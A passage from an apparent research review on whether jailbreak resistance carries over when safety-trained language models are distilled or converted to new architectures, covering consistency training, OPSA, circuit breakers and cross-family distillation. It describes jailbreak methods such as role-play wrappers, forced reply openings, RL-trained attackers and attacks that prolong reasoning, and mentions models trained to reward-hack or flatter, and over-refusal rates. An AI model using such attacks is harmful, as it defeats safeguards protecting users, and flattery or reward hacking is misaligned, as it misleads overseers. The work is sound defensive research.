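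The objective responsible compares the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to the whole reply. The more common kind compares their probabilities for the next token, separately at each position, and did not cause the problem. Strauss and colleagues proved that training on whole replies works as if the student were copying a distorted teacher at each position:

$$\tilde p_{\text{teacher}}(v)\;\propto\;p_{\text{teacher}}(v)\;e^{-D(v)}$$

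Here v is a possible next token, and D(v) is the KL divergence between the student's and the teacher's distributions over continuations after v. Tokens after which these distributions are already similar get extra weight, no matter how low a probability the teacher assigns to the tokens themselves.

Suppose the teacher begins its reply to a harmless question with "Sure" 90% of the time and "Sorry" 10%. Refusals are short and formulaic, so student and teacher agree closely after "Sorry", with a divergence of, say, 0.5. Answers are long and varied, so the divergence after "Sure" is higher, say 4. The weights become 0.9 × e⁻⁴ = 0.016 for "Sure" and 0.1 × e⁻⁰·⁵ = 0.061 for "Sorry", so the distorted teacher begins with "Sorry" 79% of the time.

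In principle, the distortion should fade as the student learns to answer like its teacher. But the student trains only on its own replies, so once it mostly refuses, it gets little practice at answering. Such a student would do very well on every test of harmful requests described above but would be nearly useless, so attack success rates should be paired with a matching test on harmless requests.

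Students do not have to inherit a teacher's over-refusal either. *SafeSteer* (2026) used a distillation method designed for safety and a teacher steered to refuse almost everything, including nearly all of 805 harmless instructions. Its students did not refuse harmless requests excessively.

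## Which training objectives could carry jailbreak resistance to a student?

The most promising objectives train the student to answer a disguised harmful request the way its teacher answers the same request asked plainly. Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind used this approach to cut the success rate of one set of jailbreaks against Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9% (*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, 2025). In almost all such experiments, however, the teacher is a frozen copy of the student, so the student already refuses most plainly worded harmful requests when training starts, whereas a newly built model may not.

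### Copying the answer to the plain request

In consistency training, the model's answer to a plain harmful request becomes its target for the same request wrapped in a jailbreak, such as a role-play scenario. The simpler version is Bias-Augmented Consistency Training (BCT), which Chua and colleagues had devised to stop models from adopting a user's mistaken opinions. Irpan and colleagues applied it to jailbreaks in four steps:

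1. Write several wrapped versions of each harmful request.
2. Record the model's current answer to the plain request.
3. Keep only the pairs where the model refuses the plain request but answers the wrapped one. This left between 830 and 1,330 examples, depending on the model.
4. Fine-tune the model for one epoch to produce the recorded answer when it receives the wrapped request.

The loss is the ordinary one for training on text:

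$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCT}} = -\log p_{\theta}(y \mid \tilde x), \qquad y \sim p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x)$$

Here x is the plain request, x̃ is the wrapped request, and y is the recorded answer. θ denotes the weights during training and θ₀ the weights before training.

BCT closely resembles ARD, with the plain request in place of the ordinary image and the wrapper in place of the perturbation. But ARD searches for a new attack against the current student at every step, while in BCT the developer prepares the wrappers once, before training. After the student has learned to refuse those, training doesn't search for wrappers that still work. The student in BCT also learns from only the text of one answer, whereas in ARD it learns from the teacher's full probabilities.

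### Matching activations

The second version, Activation Consistency Training (ACT), compares what happens inside the model as it reads the two prompts. Its loss is the average squared distance between activations:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ACT}} = \mathbb{E}_{\ell,t}\,\big\| h_{\theta,\ell,t}(\tilde x) - h_{\theta_0,\ell,t}(x) \big\|^2$$

h is the activation at layer ℓ and token t. The developer computes the target activations once, with the original weights. Matching every token made training unstable, so Irpan and colleagues used only the tokens with which both prompts end. ACT needs no recorded answers because it trains only on the prompts.

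The idea came from a test on a small Gemma model. As the model read a question containing a user's wrong suggestion, researchers copied in the activations for the same question without the suggestion. The model avoided the suggested answer 86% of the time, compared with 49% without the copying. Copying at a single layer raised the rate to only 65%.

The table gives results for two of the five models. ClearHarm and WildguardTest contain harmful requests inside jailbreaks. XSTest and WildJailbreak contain harmless requests that look harmful, so a lower score on these two means more over-refusal.

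| Model | Training | Attack success, ClearHarm | Attack success, WildguardTest | Harmless requests answered, XSTest | Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | None | 76.4% | 55.5% | 93.0% | 97.1% |
| | BCT | 11.0% | 18.4% | 93.0% | 89.4% |
| | ACT | 56.3% | 38.7% | 94.2% | 100% |
| | Older model's answers | 6.1% | 17.4% | 83.3% | 69.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
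| | BCT | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| | ACT | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| | Older model's answers | 11.2% | 13.9% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

BCT stopped far more jailbreaks than ACT but made Gemini refuse about a quarter of the harmless WildJailbreak requests. The two harmless sets are small (86 and 105 requests), and ordinary users rarely write such requests. Irpan and colleagues also trained without the harmless examples that developers usually add to limit over-refusal. ACT did better on the older Gemma 2 27B, where ClearHarm attack success fell from 71.3% to 13.5%. Training Gemini with both losses at once gave about the same result as BCT alone.

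The tests used some kinds of jailbreak that the models had seen in training and some that they had not. Irpan and colleagues prepared all the jailbreaks in advance, so the figures do not measure how well a defended model would resist an attacker who studies it.

Consistency training also assumes that the model's answer to the plain request is good. Irpan and colleagues point out that the method can make a model consistently unsafe, so they discarded requests the model already answered. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) found a related risk when it applied BCT and ACT to models deliberately trained to misbehave. The two methods reduced reward hacking (scoring well on a task by exploiting how it is graded) in 39 of 40 runs. But in models trained to flatter users, ACT made the flattery worse in 18 of 20 runs and BCT in 13 of 20. So if ordinary distillation has already made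 a student less safe, the student may be a poor source for its own targets.

### Targets from a different model

The runs that used an older model's answers are the closest thing in these experiments to a separate teacher. Irpan and colleagues trained Gemma 3 on refusals written by Gemma 2, and Gemini 2.5 Flash on refusals written by Gemini 2.0 Flash. They wanted to test whether outdated answers harm a model, and the results were mixed. On the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the older model's answers reduced ClearHarm attack success to 3.9%, compared with 33.7% for BCT. Over-refusal increased on Gemma 3 but not on Gemini. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, were 0.5 to 1.6 points lower than with BCT.

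Gemma 2 was not a robust teacher. Before any consistency training, its two sizes answered 54.4% and 71.3% of the ClearHarm jailbreaks. Gemma 3 students trained on its refusals answered 3.9% and 6.1%. The students could surpass their teacher because its failures under attack never entered their training data. ARD students can surpass their teachers for the same reason.

So this kind of training can pass one model's refusals to another, and the wrappers add the resistance. But the result doesn't show whether a hardened teacher would have produced a better student than an ordinary one. If the developer records only answers to plain requests, two teachers that refuse the same plain requests supply nearly the same targets, however much they differ under attack. To pass on that difference, the developer would also have to record the hardened teacher's responses to wrapped requests, much as AdaAD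 uses the teacher's answers on attacked images.

### Attackers that adapt to the defended model

Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, tested BCT and ACT on five reasoning models with a stronger attack. For each defended model, they used reinforcement learning to train a separate language model to write jailbreaks, rewarding it when the target complied. Each attacker had 40 attempts at each harmful request, and a request counted as broken if any attempt succeeded. The table gives attack success rates for jailbreaks prepared in advance and for the trained attacker.

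| Model | Prepared: undefended | Prepared: ACT | Prepared: BCT | Trained attacker: undefended | Trained attacker: ACT | Trained attacker: BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12.2% | 4.5% | 0.0% | 94% | 1% | 1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6% | 0.0% | 18.4% | 100% | 0% | 30% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 63.2% | 2.4% | 51.0% | 100% | 14% | 36% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 73.5% | 11.2% | 14.3% | 88% | 33% | 57% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 30.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 97% | 0% | 15.3% |

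Prepared jailbreaks made some defences look much stronger than they were. On Gemma-4-E4B, BCT seemed almost as good as ACT against prepared jailbreaks, with attack success rates of 14.3% and 11.2%, but the trained attacker broke 57% of requests against BCT and 33% against ACT. The trained attacker was not the strongest possible either. It broke fewer requests than the prepared jailbreaks did against Qwen3-1.7B with BCT, and Shah and colleagues warn that an attacker with access to the model's gradients might do better.

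Here, ACT made nearly every model more robust than BCT did, the reverse of what Irpan and colleagues found. One likely reason is that reasoning models write hundreds or thousands of tokens before they answer. BCT has to train on all of them, while ACT acts on only about six tokens, between the end of the user's request and the start of the reasoning. Irpan and colleagues had switched Gemini's reasoning off.

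Shah and colleagues tested this by replacing the defended models' reasoning with the undefended model's reasoning in favour of complying. The ACT models still refused at least 98% of the time, while BCT's defence collapsed on most models. ACT therefore seems to settle the decision to refuse before the reasoning begins. It also reduced general ability more, lowering MMLU scores by 2.7 to 7.9 points, compared with 0.4 to 2.4 for BCT.

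Gautam, Shah and colleagues reach a different conclusion for attacks in which someone writes the opening of the model's reply or uses examples in the prompt to change its persona. BCT worked well against these attacks, while methods that match internal representations either failed or also suppressed harmless behaviour. Neither version is therefore reliably better, and a developer would have to test both against the attacks that matter for the new model.

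### Scoring the student's own answers

BCT trains on answers that the developer recorded in advance, so the student may learn to recite them without learning what to do once it has started a different answer. On-policy distillation avoids this by training on the student's own replies.

Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, combined on-policy distillation with consistency training. The student receives the wrapped request and writes an answer. A frozen copy of the original model receives the plain request and computes how likely it would have been to write each of the same tokens. The training signal at token t is:

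$$\delta_t = \log p_{\theta}(y_t \mid \tilde x, y_{<t}) - \log p_{\theta_0}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Suppose the student reads the wrapped request and begins its answer with "Sure", which it gave a probability of 0.8. If the frozen copy gives "Sure" a probability of 0.02 after the plain request, δ is ln(0.8/0.02), or about 3.7, and training makes the student less likely to begin that way. If both give "Sure" the same probability, δ is zero and training doesn't change how likely it is.

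Han and colleagues trained attackers against each of their models. For Qwen3-4B, the attackers succeeded on 12% of held-out requests against BCT and 0% against the on-policy version. For Qwen3-8B, the rates were 4% and 1%. The size of the on-policy version's advantage is uncertain because the paper reports inconsistent averages for BCT. The 4% is also far below the 30% that Shah and colleagues measured for BCT on Qwen3-8B. These results depend on how the attacker was trained and which model judges the replies, so they are comparable only within one study.

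The two studies also report different side effects from BCT. In Han and colleagues' experiments, BCT reduced GPT-OSS-20B to single-digit accuracy on three general tests, while on-policy training preserved much of its ability. Shah and colleagues found that the same model lost only 2.4 points on MMLU after BCT, perhaps because they also trained on harmless prompts to limit such damage.

None of these methods searches for new jailbreaks during training, the way ARD searches for new adversarial images. That search would take a lot of computation. Shah and colleagues' attacker needed about 1,800 attempts to train against one fixed model, and a true counterpart of ARD would have to keep updating the attacker as the student changed.

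### Targeting the tokens that decide a refusal

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, also let the student write its own answers, but they make the teacher safer with an instruction instead of a plainer request. Their method, OPSA, again uses a frozen copy of the student as the teacher. When the request is harmful, the teacher's prompt includes an instruction to refuse briefly and not to offer a partial or educational version. When the request is harmless, the instruction is to answer helpfully without added warnings. The student never sees either instruction. The loss is:

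$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OPSA}} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid q)} \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid c, q, y_{<t}) \,\big\|\, p_{\theta}(\cdot \mid q, y_{<t})\big)$$

q is the request, c the teacher's instruction and y the student's answer. In practice, Fu and colleagues average this divergence with its reverse.

The loss concentrates on the tokens that determine whether the answer is a refusal because the two models disagree most there. Fu and colleagues measured this disagreement on 500 answers from a small Qwen model to harmful prompts. It was highest within the first ten tokens and faded after about the thirtieth. It was also high at words that open a compliant answer, such as "Sure" and "Here", and at formatting marks that begin a structured answer.

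Suppose the student begins with "Sure" 90% of the time and "Sorry" 10%, while the instructed teacher begins with "Sure" 5% of the time and "Sorry" 95%. The divergence on that token is about 2.0. If the two models nearly agree on the next 99 tokens, with a divergence of 0.01 each, the first token accounts for two-thirds of the total. When the student writes "Sure", the teacher scores the continuation from that point, so the student is trained to switch to a refusal after a compliant start. Training on recorded refusals doesn't include such continuations.

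The teacher's instruction has to work well. Fu and colleagues generated 30 candidate instructions and measured each one's flip rate, the share of harmful requests for which the instruction turns the frozen model's unsafe answer into a safe one. A mild instruction flipped 9% to 19% of requests, depending on the model, and the strongest one flipped 54% to 78%. Students of teachers with higher flip rates gave fewer harmful answers. They also refused more harmless requests. On one set, students refused 17% to 24% with the strongest instruction and 0% to 4% with the mild one, although Fu and colleagues write that over-refusal did not rise correspondingly. These students trained on only 96 harmful requests each, so the effect may be smaller with more data.

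The main experiment used five reasoning models and about 40,000 prompts. It compared OPSA with two methods that train on text. ThinkSafe trains on refusals that the model itself writes when told to refuse. SafeChain trains on safe answers from a different model, a 70-billion-parameter student of DeepSeek-R1. The table gives averages over the five models, calculated from the individual results. Each column is an average of several tests.

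| Training | Harmful answers | Harmless requests refused | Reasoning and coding accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1% | 0.7% | 68.3% |
| SafeChain | 41.3% | 1.6% | 63.8% |
| ThinkSafe | 17.2% | 9.9% | 64.8% |
| OPSA | 12.5% | 7.0% | 67.9% |

Models trained with OPSA gave the fewest harmful answers on average and kept almost all their reasoning ability, but they refused ten times as many harmless requests as the untrained models. OPSA did not beat ThinkSafe on every test. On Qwen3-1.7B, the OPSA model refused 20.8% of the requests in one harmless set, while the ThinkSafe model refused 7.6%.

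SafeChain is the only method here with a separate teacher, and it did worst. On Qwen3-8B it raised the rate of harmful answers from 27.3% to 34.0%. This is weak evidence against separate teachers, because SafeChain's teacher belongs to the family of DeepSeek-R1 students that Li and colleagues ranked among the most vulnerable. SafeChain also has a different training objective from OPSA, since it trains the student to copy text rather than match probabilities.

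Fu and colleagues also tested four kinds of jailbreak on 159 harmful requests. OPSA resisted jailbreaks best when the attacker wrote the opening of the reply, which fits its focus on early tokens. These attacks never succeeded on two of the Qwen models. OPSA was weakest against an attacker model that keeps rewriting a request in response to the target's replies. Against that attacker, it did worse than ThinkSafe on three of the five models, and the attack still succeeded 12.8% of the time on Qwen3-8B, down from 29.8% before training.

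A model can also have a low average attack success rate and still be vulnerable on most requests. Human-written jailbreak templates succeeded against the OPSA version of Qwen3-8B in 0.7% of attempts, but at least one template worked for 61.6% of the requests.

### Answers written with a safety specification in view

Deliberative alignment is a well-known forerunner of OPSA's hidden instruction. OpenAI researchers introduced it in December 2024 and used it for the company's o-series reasoning models. The developer gives a model a harmful or borderline request together with the written safety rules that apply, and keeps the reasoning and the answer. The model then trains on this text with the rules removed from the prompt, so it has to recall them and reason about them. Since the training data is text, a developer could also use it to train a different model.

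Deliberative alignment's later record is mixed. Shah and colleagues cite several studies in which reasoning became a new point of attack. In one, models recognised a request as harmful early in their reasoning, then gradually reasoned their way to treating it as acceptable. In others, attackers imitated a model's safety reasoning or prolonged its reasoning until the refusal weakened. One of these attacks worked on OpenAI's o1 and o3. Shah and colleagues conclude that the bet on more deliberate reasoning "is not fully paying out". But most of this evidence concerns reasoning models in general, so it does not show how much worse those models would be without deliberative alignment.

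Han and colleagues tested a similar idea without recorded answers. The teacher's prompt included a relevant safety fact, for example that children under two should not eat whole cherry tomatoes, while the student saw only the user's request for a recipe. Training on the student's own answers taught it to raise such concerns in subjects it had not trained on. This worked better than training on recorded text for two of three models and equally well for the third. One model, Llama-3.1-8B, also became more cautious on harmless requests, and its score fell from 0.89 to 0.81.

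### Attacking or redirecting activations

The closest counterpart to adversarial training for images is latent adversarial training, which Casper and colleagues proposed in 2024. It uses the same nested objective as Mądry and colleagues but lets the attacker change activations instead of pixels:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(\theta,\, h(x)+\delta,\, y\big)\Big]$$

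Here h(x) is an activation for the prompt x, and y is the answer that the model should keep giving. An attacker can change an activation by any small amount, which is impossible with words, so the perturbation budget and gradient steps work again. However, many of these changes may not correspond to any prompt that a person could write, and a real jailbreak may move the activations further than the budget allows.

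Circuit breakers, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, can be trained without an attacker. The developer collects harmful examples and trains the model so that its activations on them become perpendicular to the original ones, which disrupts the harmful answer. Shah and colleagues contrast this with ACT, which moves the activations for a jailbreak towards those the model already has for the same request without the jailbreak. They add that circuit breakers have rarely been evaluated on reasoning models.

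As described by Irpan et al. and Shah et al., all of these methods defend a single network. Both groups' ACT experiments take the target activations from the same model before training, and neither group reports using activations to transfer resistance from one model to another.

Using activation consistency training (ACT) to match a student's activations to a teacher's would be difficult. The two models' activations usually differ in length, and their entries don't correspond, so a developer cannot subtract one from the other. ACT also needs both prompts to end in the same tokens, but different model families mark the start of a reply differently. The developer could train a translation between the two sets of activations, but training might then reduce the loss by improving the translation without changing the student's behaviour.

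One finding suggests that a training objective could target just the average change a defense makes to the teacher's activations. Shah and colleagues computed this average at each layer for ACT on Qwen3-8B. Adding the resulting direction to the undefended model made it refuse almost all jailbreaks, but also about 21% of harmless prompts. Subtracting it from the defended model made that model comply with most jailbreaks. The effect was clear on the two Qwen models but only partial on the other three.

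Output probabilities are easier to compare across models. In *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) used Llama 3 to find the 500 tokens whose probability as the first token of a reply differs most between harmful and harmless requests. They translated these tokens into other models' vocabularies and used them to filter harmful requests, which worked on models from several families. This suggests that a student could learn from a teacher's first-token probabilities even if their vocabularies differ, though the filter is not a distillation method.

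### How the methods compare

The results with frozen copies as teachers do not show that resistance can pass to a new model. A frozen copy shares the student's vocabulary, activations and existing refusals, so training only has to extend those refusals to disguised requests. A new model may share none of these with its teacher. The two experiments with a separate teacher, SafeChain and Gemma 3's training on an older model's answers, used teachers that had not been hardened. The table includes ARD for comparison.

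| Method | What the student sees | What it must match | Same network as teacher? | Attacks used in testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARD (images) | An image attacked afresh at each step | Teacher's probabilities for the ordinary image | Usually different | Gradient attacks on each student |
| BCT | A request in a wrapper prepared in advance | Recorded answer to the plain request | Yes, except when Irpan and colleagues used an older model's answers | Prepared jailbreaks; attackers trained against each model |
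| ACT | A request in a wrapper prepared in advance | Activations for the plain request at the last shared tokens | Yes | Prepared jailbreaks; attackers trained against each model |
| On-policy consistency training | A wrapped request and its own answer | Frozen copy's probabilities after the plain request | Yes | Attackers trained against each model |
| OPSA | A request without the teacher's instruction, and its own answer | Probabilities of a frozen copy that has the instruction | Yes | Prepared jailbreaks; forced openings; an attacker that rewrites requests but has no training against the model |
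| Deliberative alignment | A request without the safety rules | Reasoning and answer written with the rules in view | Yes, though the text could train another model | Later attacks on the model's reasoning |
| Latent adversarial training | A prompt whose activations an attacker has changed | The desired answer | No teacher | Not part of these comparisons |
| Circuit breakers | Harmful examples | Activations perpendicular to the original ones | Yes | Little testing on reasoning models |

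## Would a hardened model's resistance survive conversion into a new architecture?

As of October 2026, no one seems to have published a test of this. Developers have converted transformer language models into several other architectures, but they tested the results for general ability, and none seems to have reported refusal or jailbreak resistance before and after conversion. The closest evidence, from distillation between transformer families, suggests that a converted model would keep only part of the original's resistance.

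### How developers convert language models

A transformer's attention layers store a record of every token and use all of it to process each new one, so memory use grows with the length of the text. State-space models such as Mamba and recurrent models such as RWKV compress earlier text into a fixed-size state. Linear attention takes less compute than standard attention and can also run with a fixed-size state. Diffusion language models fill in masked words, and each position can use the text on both sides of it.

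Training any of these from scratch is expensive. Qwen3-8B, a transformer, was trained on 36 trillion tokens. Chattopadhyay, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Priming*, turned it into a part-attention, part-state-space hybrid with fewer than 150 billion. They did this in four steps:

1. Replace each attention layer in turn with one that sees only the last 2,048 tokens, and measure how much ability the model loses. The half of the layers that matter least will become state-space layers.
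2. Copy everything else unchanged, and start each new layer from the weights of the attention layer it replaces.
3. Train the new layers on web text until the hybrid's final activations match the original's.
4. Train the whole hybrid to predict the next token of instruction or reasoning data.

Most conversions reuse weights in a similar way, which *Joint Fine-tuning and Conversion of Pretrained Speech and Language Models* (2024) describes as the general practice. The table includes two Mamba conversions, one by Chattopadhyay and colleagues and one from *Attention to Mamba* (Moudgil, Huang and colleagues, 2026). The diffusion model comes from *Don't Retrain, Align* (2026). Chattopadhyay and colleagues describe SUPRA and Liger, and *RADLADS* (2025) describes the work by Gerstenberger and colleagues.

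| Conversion | New design | Student's starting weights | What the student learns to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priming | Half attention, half state-space | Copied, with new layers started from the old ones | Original's final activations, then the next token |
| Attention to Mamba | Mamba, with no attention | Copied, with new layers started from the old attention weights and a learned approximation of attention | Output of each attention layer, then further fine-tuning |
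| SUPRA | Linear attention | Copied | The next token, with no teacher |
| Liger | Gated recurrent | Copied, with gates built from existing weights | Fine-tuned with LoRA |
| *Don't Retrain, Align* | Diffusion | Copied, with attention opened to both directions | Internal representations of the frozen original |
| Gerstenberger and colleagues (2020) | Linear attention or another recurrent design | Fresh | Teacher's output probabilities |

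*RADLADS* aligns the attention layers first and then the output probabilities. Chattopadhyay and colleagues report that this took only 350 to 700 million tokens. *Llamba* (2025) reports good recurrent models trained on under 0.1% of the usual data.

These conversions preserve general ability well. The 32-billion-parameter reasoning hybrid averaged 63.0 on eight benchmarks, compared with 64.1 for the original transformer after the same final training. Moudgil and colleagues' one-billion-parameter student has a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of 14.01, close to its teacher's 13.86. The benchmarks in *Priming* cover knowledge, mathematics, coding, tool use, instruction following and long documents, but not refusal. Moudgil and colleagues started from Pythia, a family of pretrained models that had no safety training.

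Good scores on ordinary accuracy benchmarks are weak evidence of how a model will behave under attack. Wang cites tests of distilled code models in which the student's ordinary accuracy held up, but its performance under adversarial attack fell up to 285% more than the teacher's.

### What a converted model might keep and lose

When a conversion copies weights, the successor starts with exact copies of many of the hardened model's weights, an advantage that the image students lacked. In a hybrid like the one above, half of the attention layers and all the feed-forward layers (which process each token separately) keep any changes that hardening made to them.

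But the later steps can undo some of this. Step 3 compares the two models on web text, which contains few jailbreaks, so the new layers could match the old ones there and still respond differently to a disguised harmful request. The student in the two-number example also went wrong on inputs its training never covered. Step 4 trains on instruction or reasoning data, and training on ordinary data of this kind made chat models less likely to refuse even when their architecture stayed the same.

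The new layers may also handle long prompts differently, because a fixed-size state loses detail as the text grows. *HydraHead* (2026) notes that simple distillation into such designs often harms tasks that depend on recall. In a test by Chattopadhyay and colleagues at 128,000 tokens, hybrids with evenly spaced attention layers reached 52% of the transformer's score, while those that kept the most important attention layers reached 82%. A safety instruction at the start of a long conversation might therefore lose its influence, and a jailbreak that depends on many earlier messages might become less effective.

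Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, give some reason to expect that refusal itself can work in the new architecture. They studied the refusal direction in separately trained transformers, state-space models, a recurrent RWKV model and a hybrid. They found a rotation that aligns one model's activations with another's and used it to transfer the transformer's refusal direction. Removing the transferred direction from a state-space model made it answer harmful requests, while removing a random direction had much less effect. The result was weaker for RWKV.

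A detector for harmful prompts could also move between architectures. A detector carried over from Llama to a Mamba model caught 11.4 percentage points more harmful prompts than one trained from the same few labelled examples, with both at a 5% false-alarm rate. A developer might therefore keep an external safeguard even if the conversion weakened the model's own refusals. But the refusal direction has to be measured again at the right place in each architecture. Bosco and Srinivasan found that it controls refusal when they estimate it from a layer's own output, but not when they estimate it from the running total to which each layer adds its output.

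A model can learn to handle a new input format without reliably refusing harmful requests in it. *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (2026) adapted Llama 3 8B to text in a transformed form with the same meaning. The model failed to refuse 40.3% of harmful requests in that form, though it still reliably refused those in ordinary text. Adding refusal examples in ordinary text lowered the failure rate only to 38.3%, while the same examples in the transformed form lowered it to 8.3%. The architecture stayed the same, so this is only an analogy, but it suggests that a developer should provide refusal examples in whatever form the new model will process.

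Diffusion models pose a particular problem because shallow alignment places refusal mostly in the first few tokens of a reply. A model that can fill in words anywhere in the reply need not settle those tokens first. The conversion could also lose little if the weights remain compatible. *AR-MAP* (2026) adds the weight changes from preference training (training on which of two replies people prefer) to a diffusion model built from the same original:

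$$W_{\text{aligned diffusion}} \approx W_{\text{original}} + \tau_{\text{diffusion}} + \gamma\,\tau_{\text{preference}}$$

Each τ is the change in weights from one kind of training, and γ sets how strongly to apply the preference training. A developer could in principle add the weight changes from training against jailbreaks in the same way. But those changes would have a different effect in the diffusion model if hardening depends on reading and writing from left to right, which it might.

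### Evidence from a change of model family

*Can Native Safety Travel?* comes closest to measuring how well a specially trained model's safety transfers to a different model family. Its teacher is SafeLM-1.7B, a small model pretrained partly on safety material, including web documents rewritten as refusals. This makes its refusals unusually resistant to later fine-tuning. The researchers distilled it into SmolLM2-1.7B, its ordinary counterpart, and into two larger Llama models, then fine-tuned every model on school maths problems. All the students are transformers that started from their own pretrained weights.

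Llama's tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens) differs from the teacher's, so the training has to compare probabilities over matching stretches of text. Suppose "cannot" is one token for the student but two for the teacher, "can" and "not". If the teacher gives "can" a probability of 0.5 and then "not" a probability of 0.8, its probability for the whole word is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, which can be compared with the student's. A cruder method that pairs tokens by position left the smaller Llama less safe than training without a teacher (23.58% against 18.74%).

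The table gives the average attack success rate on plain harmful requests after the maths fine-tuning. The teacher's average after ordinary safety training was 0.80%. The last column, calculated from the others, is the share of the gap between the teacher and the teacher-free student that distillation closed.

| Student | Trained without the teacher | Distilled from the teacher | Share of gap closed |
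|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2, 1.7 billion | 14.16% | 5.16% | 67% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 18.74% | 11.57% | 40% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 16.66% | 11.86% | 30% |

Students from the teacher's own family inherited a good part of its resistance to fine-tuning, but those from another family inherited much less. Before the maths fine-tuning, every model in the table answered fewer than 3% of the requests, so a test at that point would have missed the difference. This matters for conversions because they usually end with fine-tuning.

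The way the student learned mattered as much as the teacher. Training SmolLM2 on text that the teacher wrote gave a rate of 15.47% (lower is safer), slightly worse than using no teacher, while correcting the student's own text gave 5.16%. A teacher with only ordinary safety training gave 15.82%. When harmful examples replaced a tenth of the maths data, the SmolLM2 student was still slightly safer than the teacher-free one (51.0% against 57.4% on another set of harmful questions). When they replaced a fifth, the student lost this advantage, although the teacher's own rate was only 23.2%.

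None of these tests used jailbreaks, and the teacher was not trained specifically to resist them. The study therefore shows that durable refusals partially transfer across model families, but durable refusal is related to jailbreak resistance rather than the same property.

### How far the image results carry over

ARD works because the attacker's options form a small, known region around each image, which the developer can search with little computation. Language is harder to search, even when there are fewer options. With a budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 levels, which gives about 10³⁷⁸⁰ possible images, while a wrapper of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has only about 10⁹⁴ possibilities. But nearby images have similar losses, and an attacker can use a single gradient to decide how to change every pixel value at once. Tokens have no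 such order, so a gradient is a poor predictor of what happens when one token replaces another. A jailbreak can also have any length, so a student that resists every 20-token wrapper may still fail against a longer one.

The correct answer is also less certain for text than for images. A cat photograph still shows a cat after a change of 8/255, so the teacher's answer to the original is a sensible target. But adding text to a request can change what the user is asking for. A question about a poison is a different request when the user adds that a child has swallowed it, and a model that learned to ignore all surrounding text would refuse to help. Consistency training therefore needs examples in which the added text disguises a request without changing its purpose.

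KDIGA can match input gradients because image classifiers take the same pixels as input, but language models with different tokenizers may split a sentence into different numbers of tokens and represent each token with a vector of a different length. Internal activations can differ in the same ways. *OPRD* (2026) distills a four-billion-parameter Qwen model into a smaller Qwen model with the same vocabulary, but still needs an extra component to translate between their activations, which have 2,560 numbers in the larger model and 2,048 in the smaller one.

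A conversion that keeps the tokenizer and the size of the activations largely avoids this obstacle. Chattopadhyay and colleagues already compare the two models' final activations number by number. In step 3, a developer could add disguised harmful requests to the web text and train the successor to match the hardened original's activations on them. This would resemble AdaAD, which uses the teacher's response to attacked images, except that the developer would prepare the attacks in advance. No published work seems to have tried this. The method could fail if the new layers matched the original on familiar jailbreaks but not on new ones.

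The main lesson from clean-input distillation is that two models can agree on the training data and still differ elsewhere, which does not depend on image inputs or perturbation budgets. The numerical results apply much less widely. For example, a label weight of 1% reduced a student's robustness by ten points, but that result can't be used to estimate how much web text or instruction data a converted language model can tolerate.

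### Shared weak points

A successor may resemble its predecessor closely enough to be vulnerable to the same attacks. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, compared 20 open transformers from three families on 10,329 jailbreak prompts. They measured similarity by checking how often two models' activations placed the same prompts close together, using 10,000 harmless prompts. Jailbreaks that worked well on one model tended to work on similar models, and no pair of highly similar models showed weak transfer. Some dissimilar pairs also shared many weaknesses.

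They then distilled three teachers into students from other families, training only on the teachers' answers to harmless instructions and the students' own refusals. The students became more similar to their teachers, and jailbreaks that worked on a student became more likely to work on its teacher. In one pair, the similarity score rose from 0.28 to 0.42.

For a converted model, the important direction of attack transfer is from predecessor to successor, the opposite of the one the distillation experiment measured. But the comparison of the 20 models averaged both directions, and a conversion that copies most of the weights probably produces a model at least as similar to its predecessor as these students were to their teacher. So attacks known to work on the predecessor are an obvious first test of the successor.

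A successor can be vulnerable to jailbreaks in the same order as its predecessor and still be much less resistant. Angell and colleagues measured how well a jailbreak's strength on one model ranks its chance of success on another. Suppose three jailbreaks score 0.05, 0.10 and 0.30 on a hardened predecessor and 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 on its successor, with 0.5 or more counting as a success. The order is the same on both models, so by this measure the jailbreaks transfer perfectly, even though none succeeds on the predecessor and two succeed on the successor.

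### Abilities that a fresh student never learns

A student trained from scratch could instead be safer because it may lack the harmful ability altogether. Refusal training and many unlearning methods (which try to remove knowledge from a trained model) leave much of the ability in the weights, where a jailbreak or further training can bring it back. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) examines whether a new student trained only on such a model's outputs fails to acquire what the teacher suppressed.

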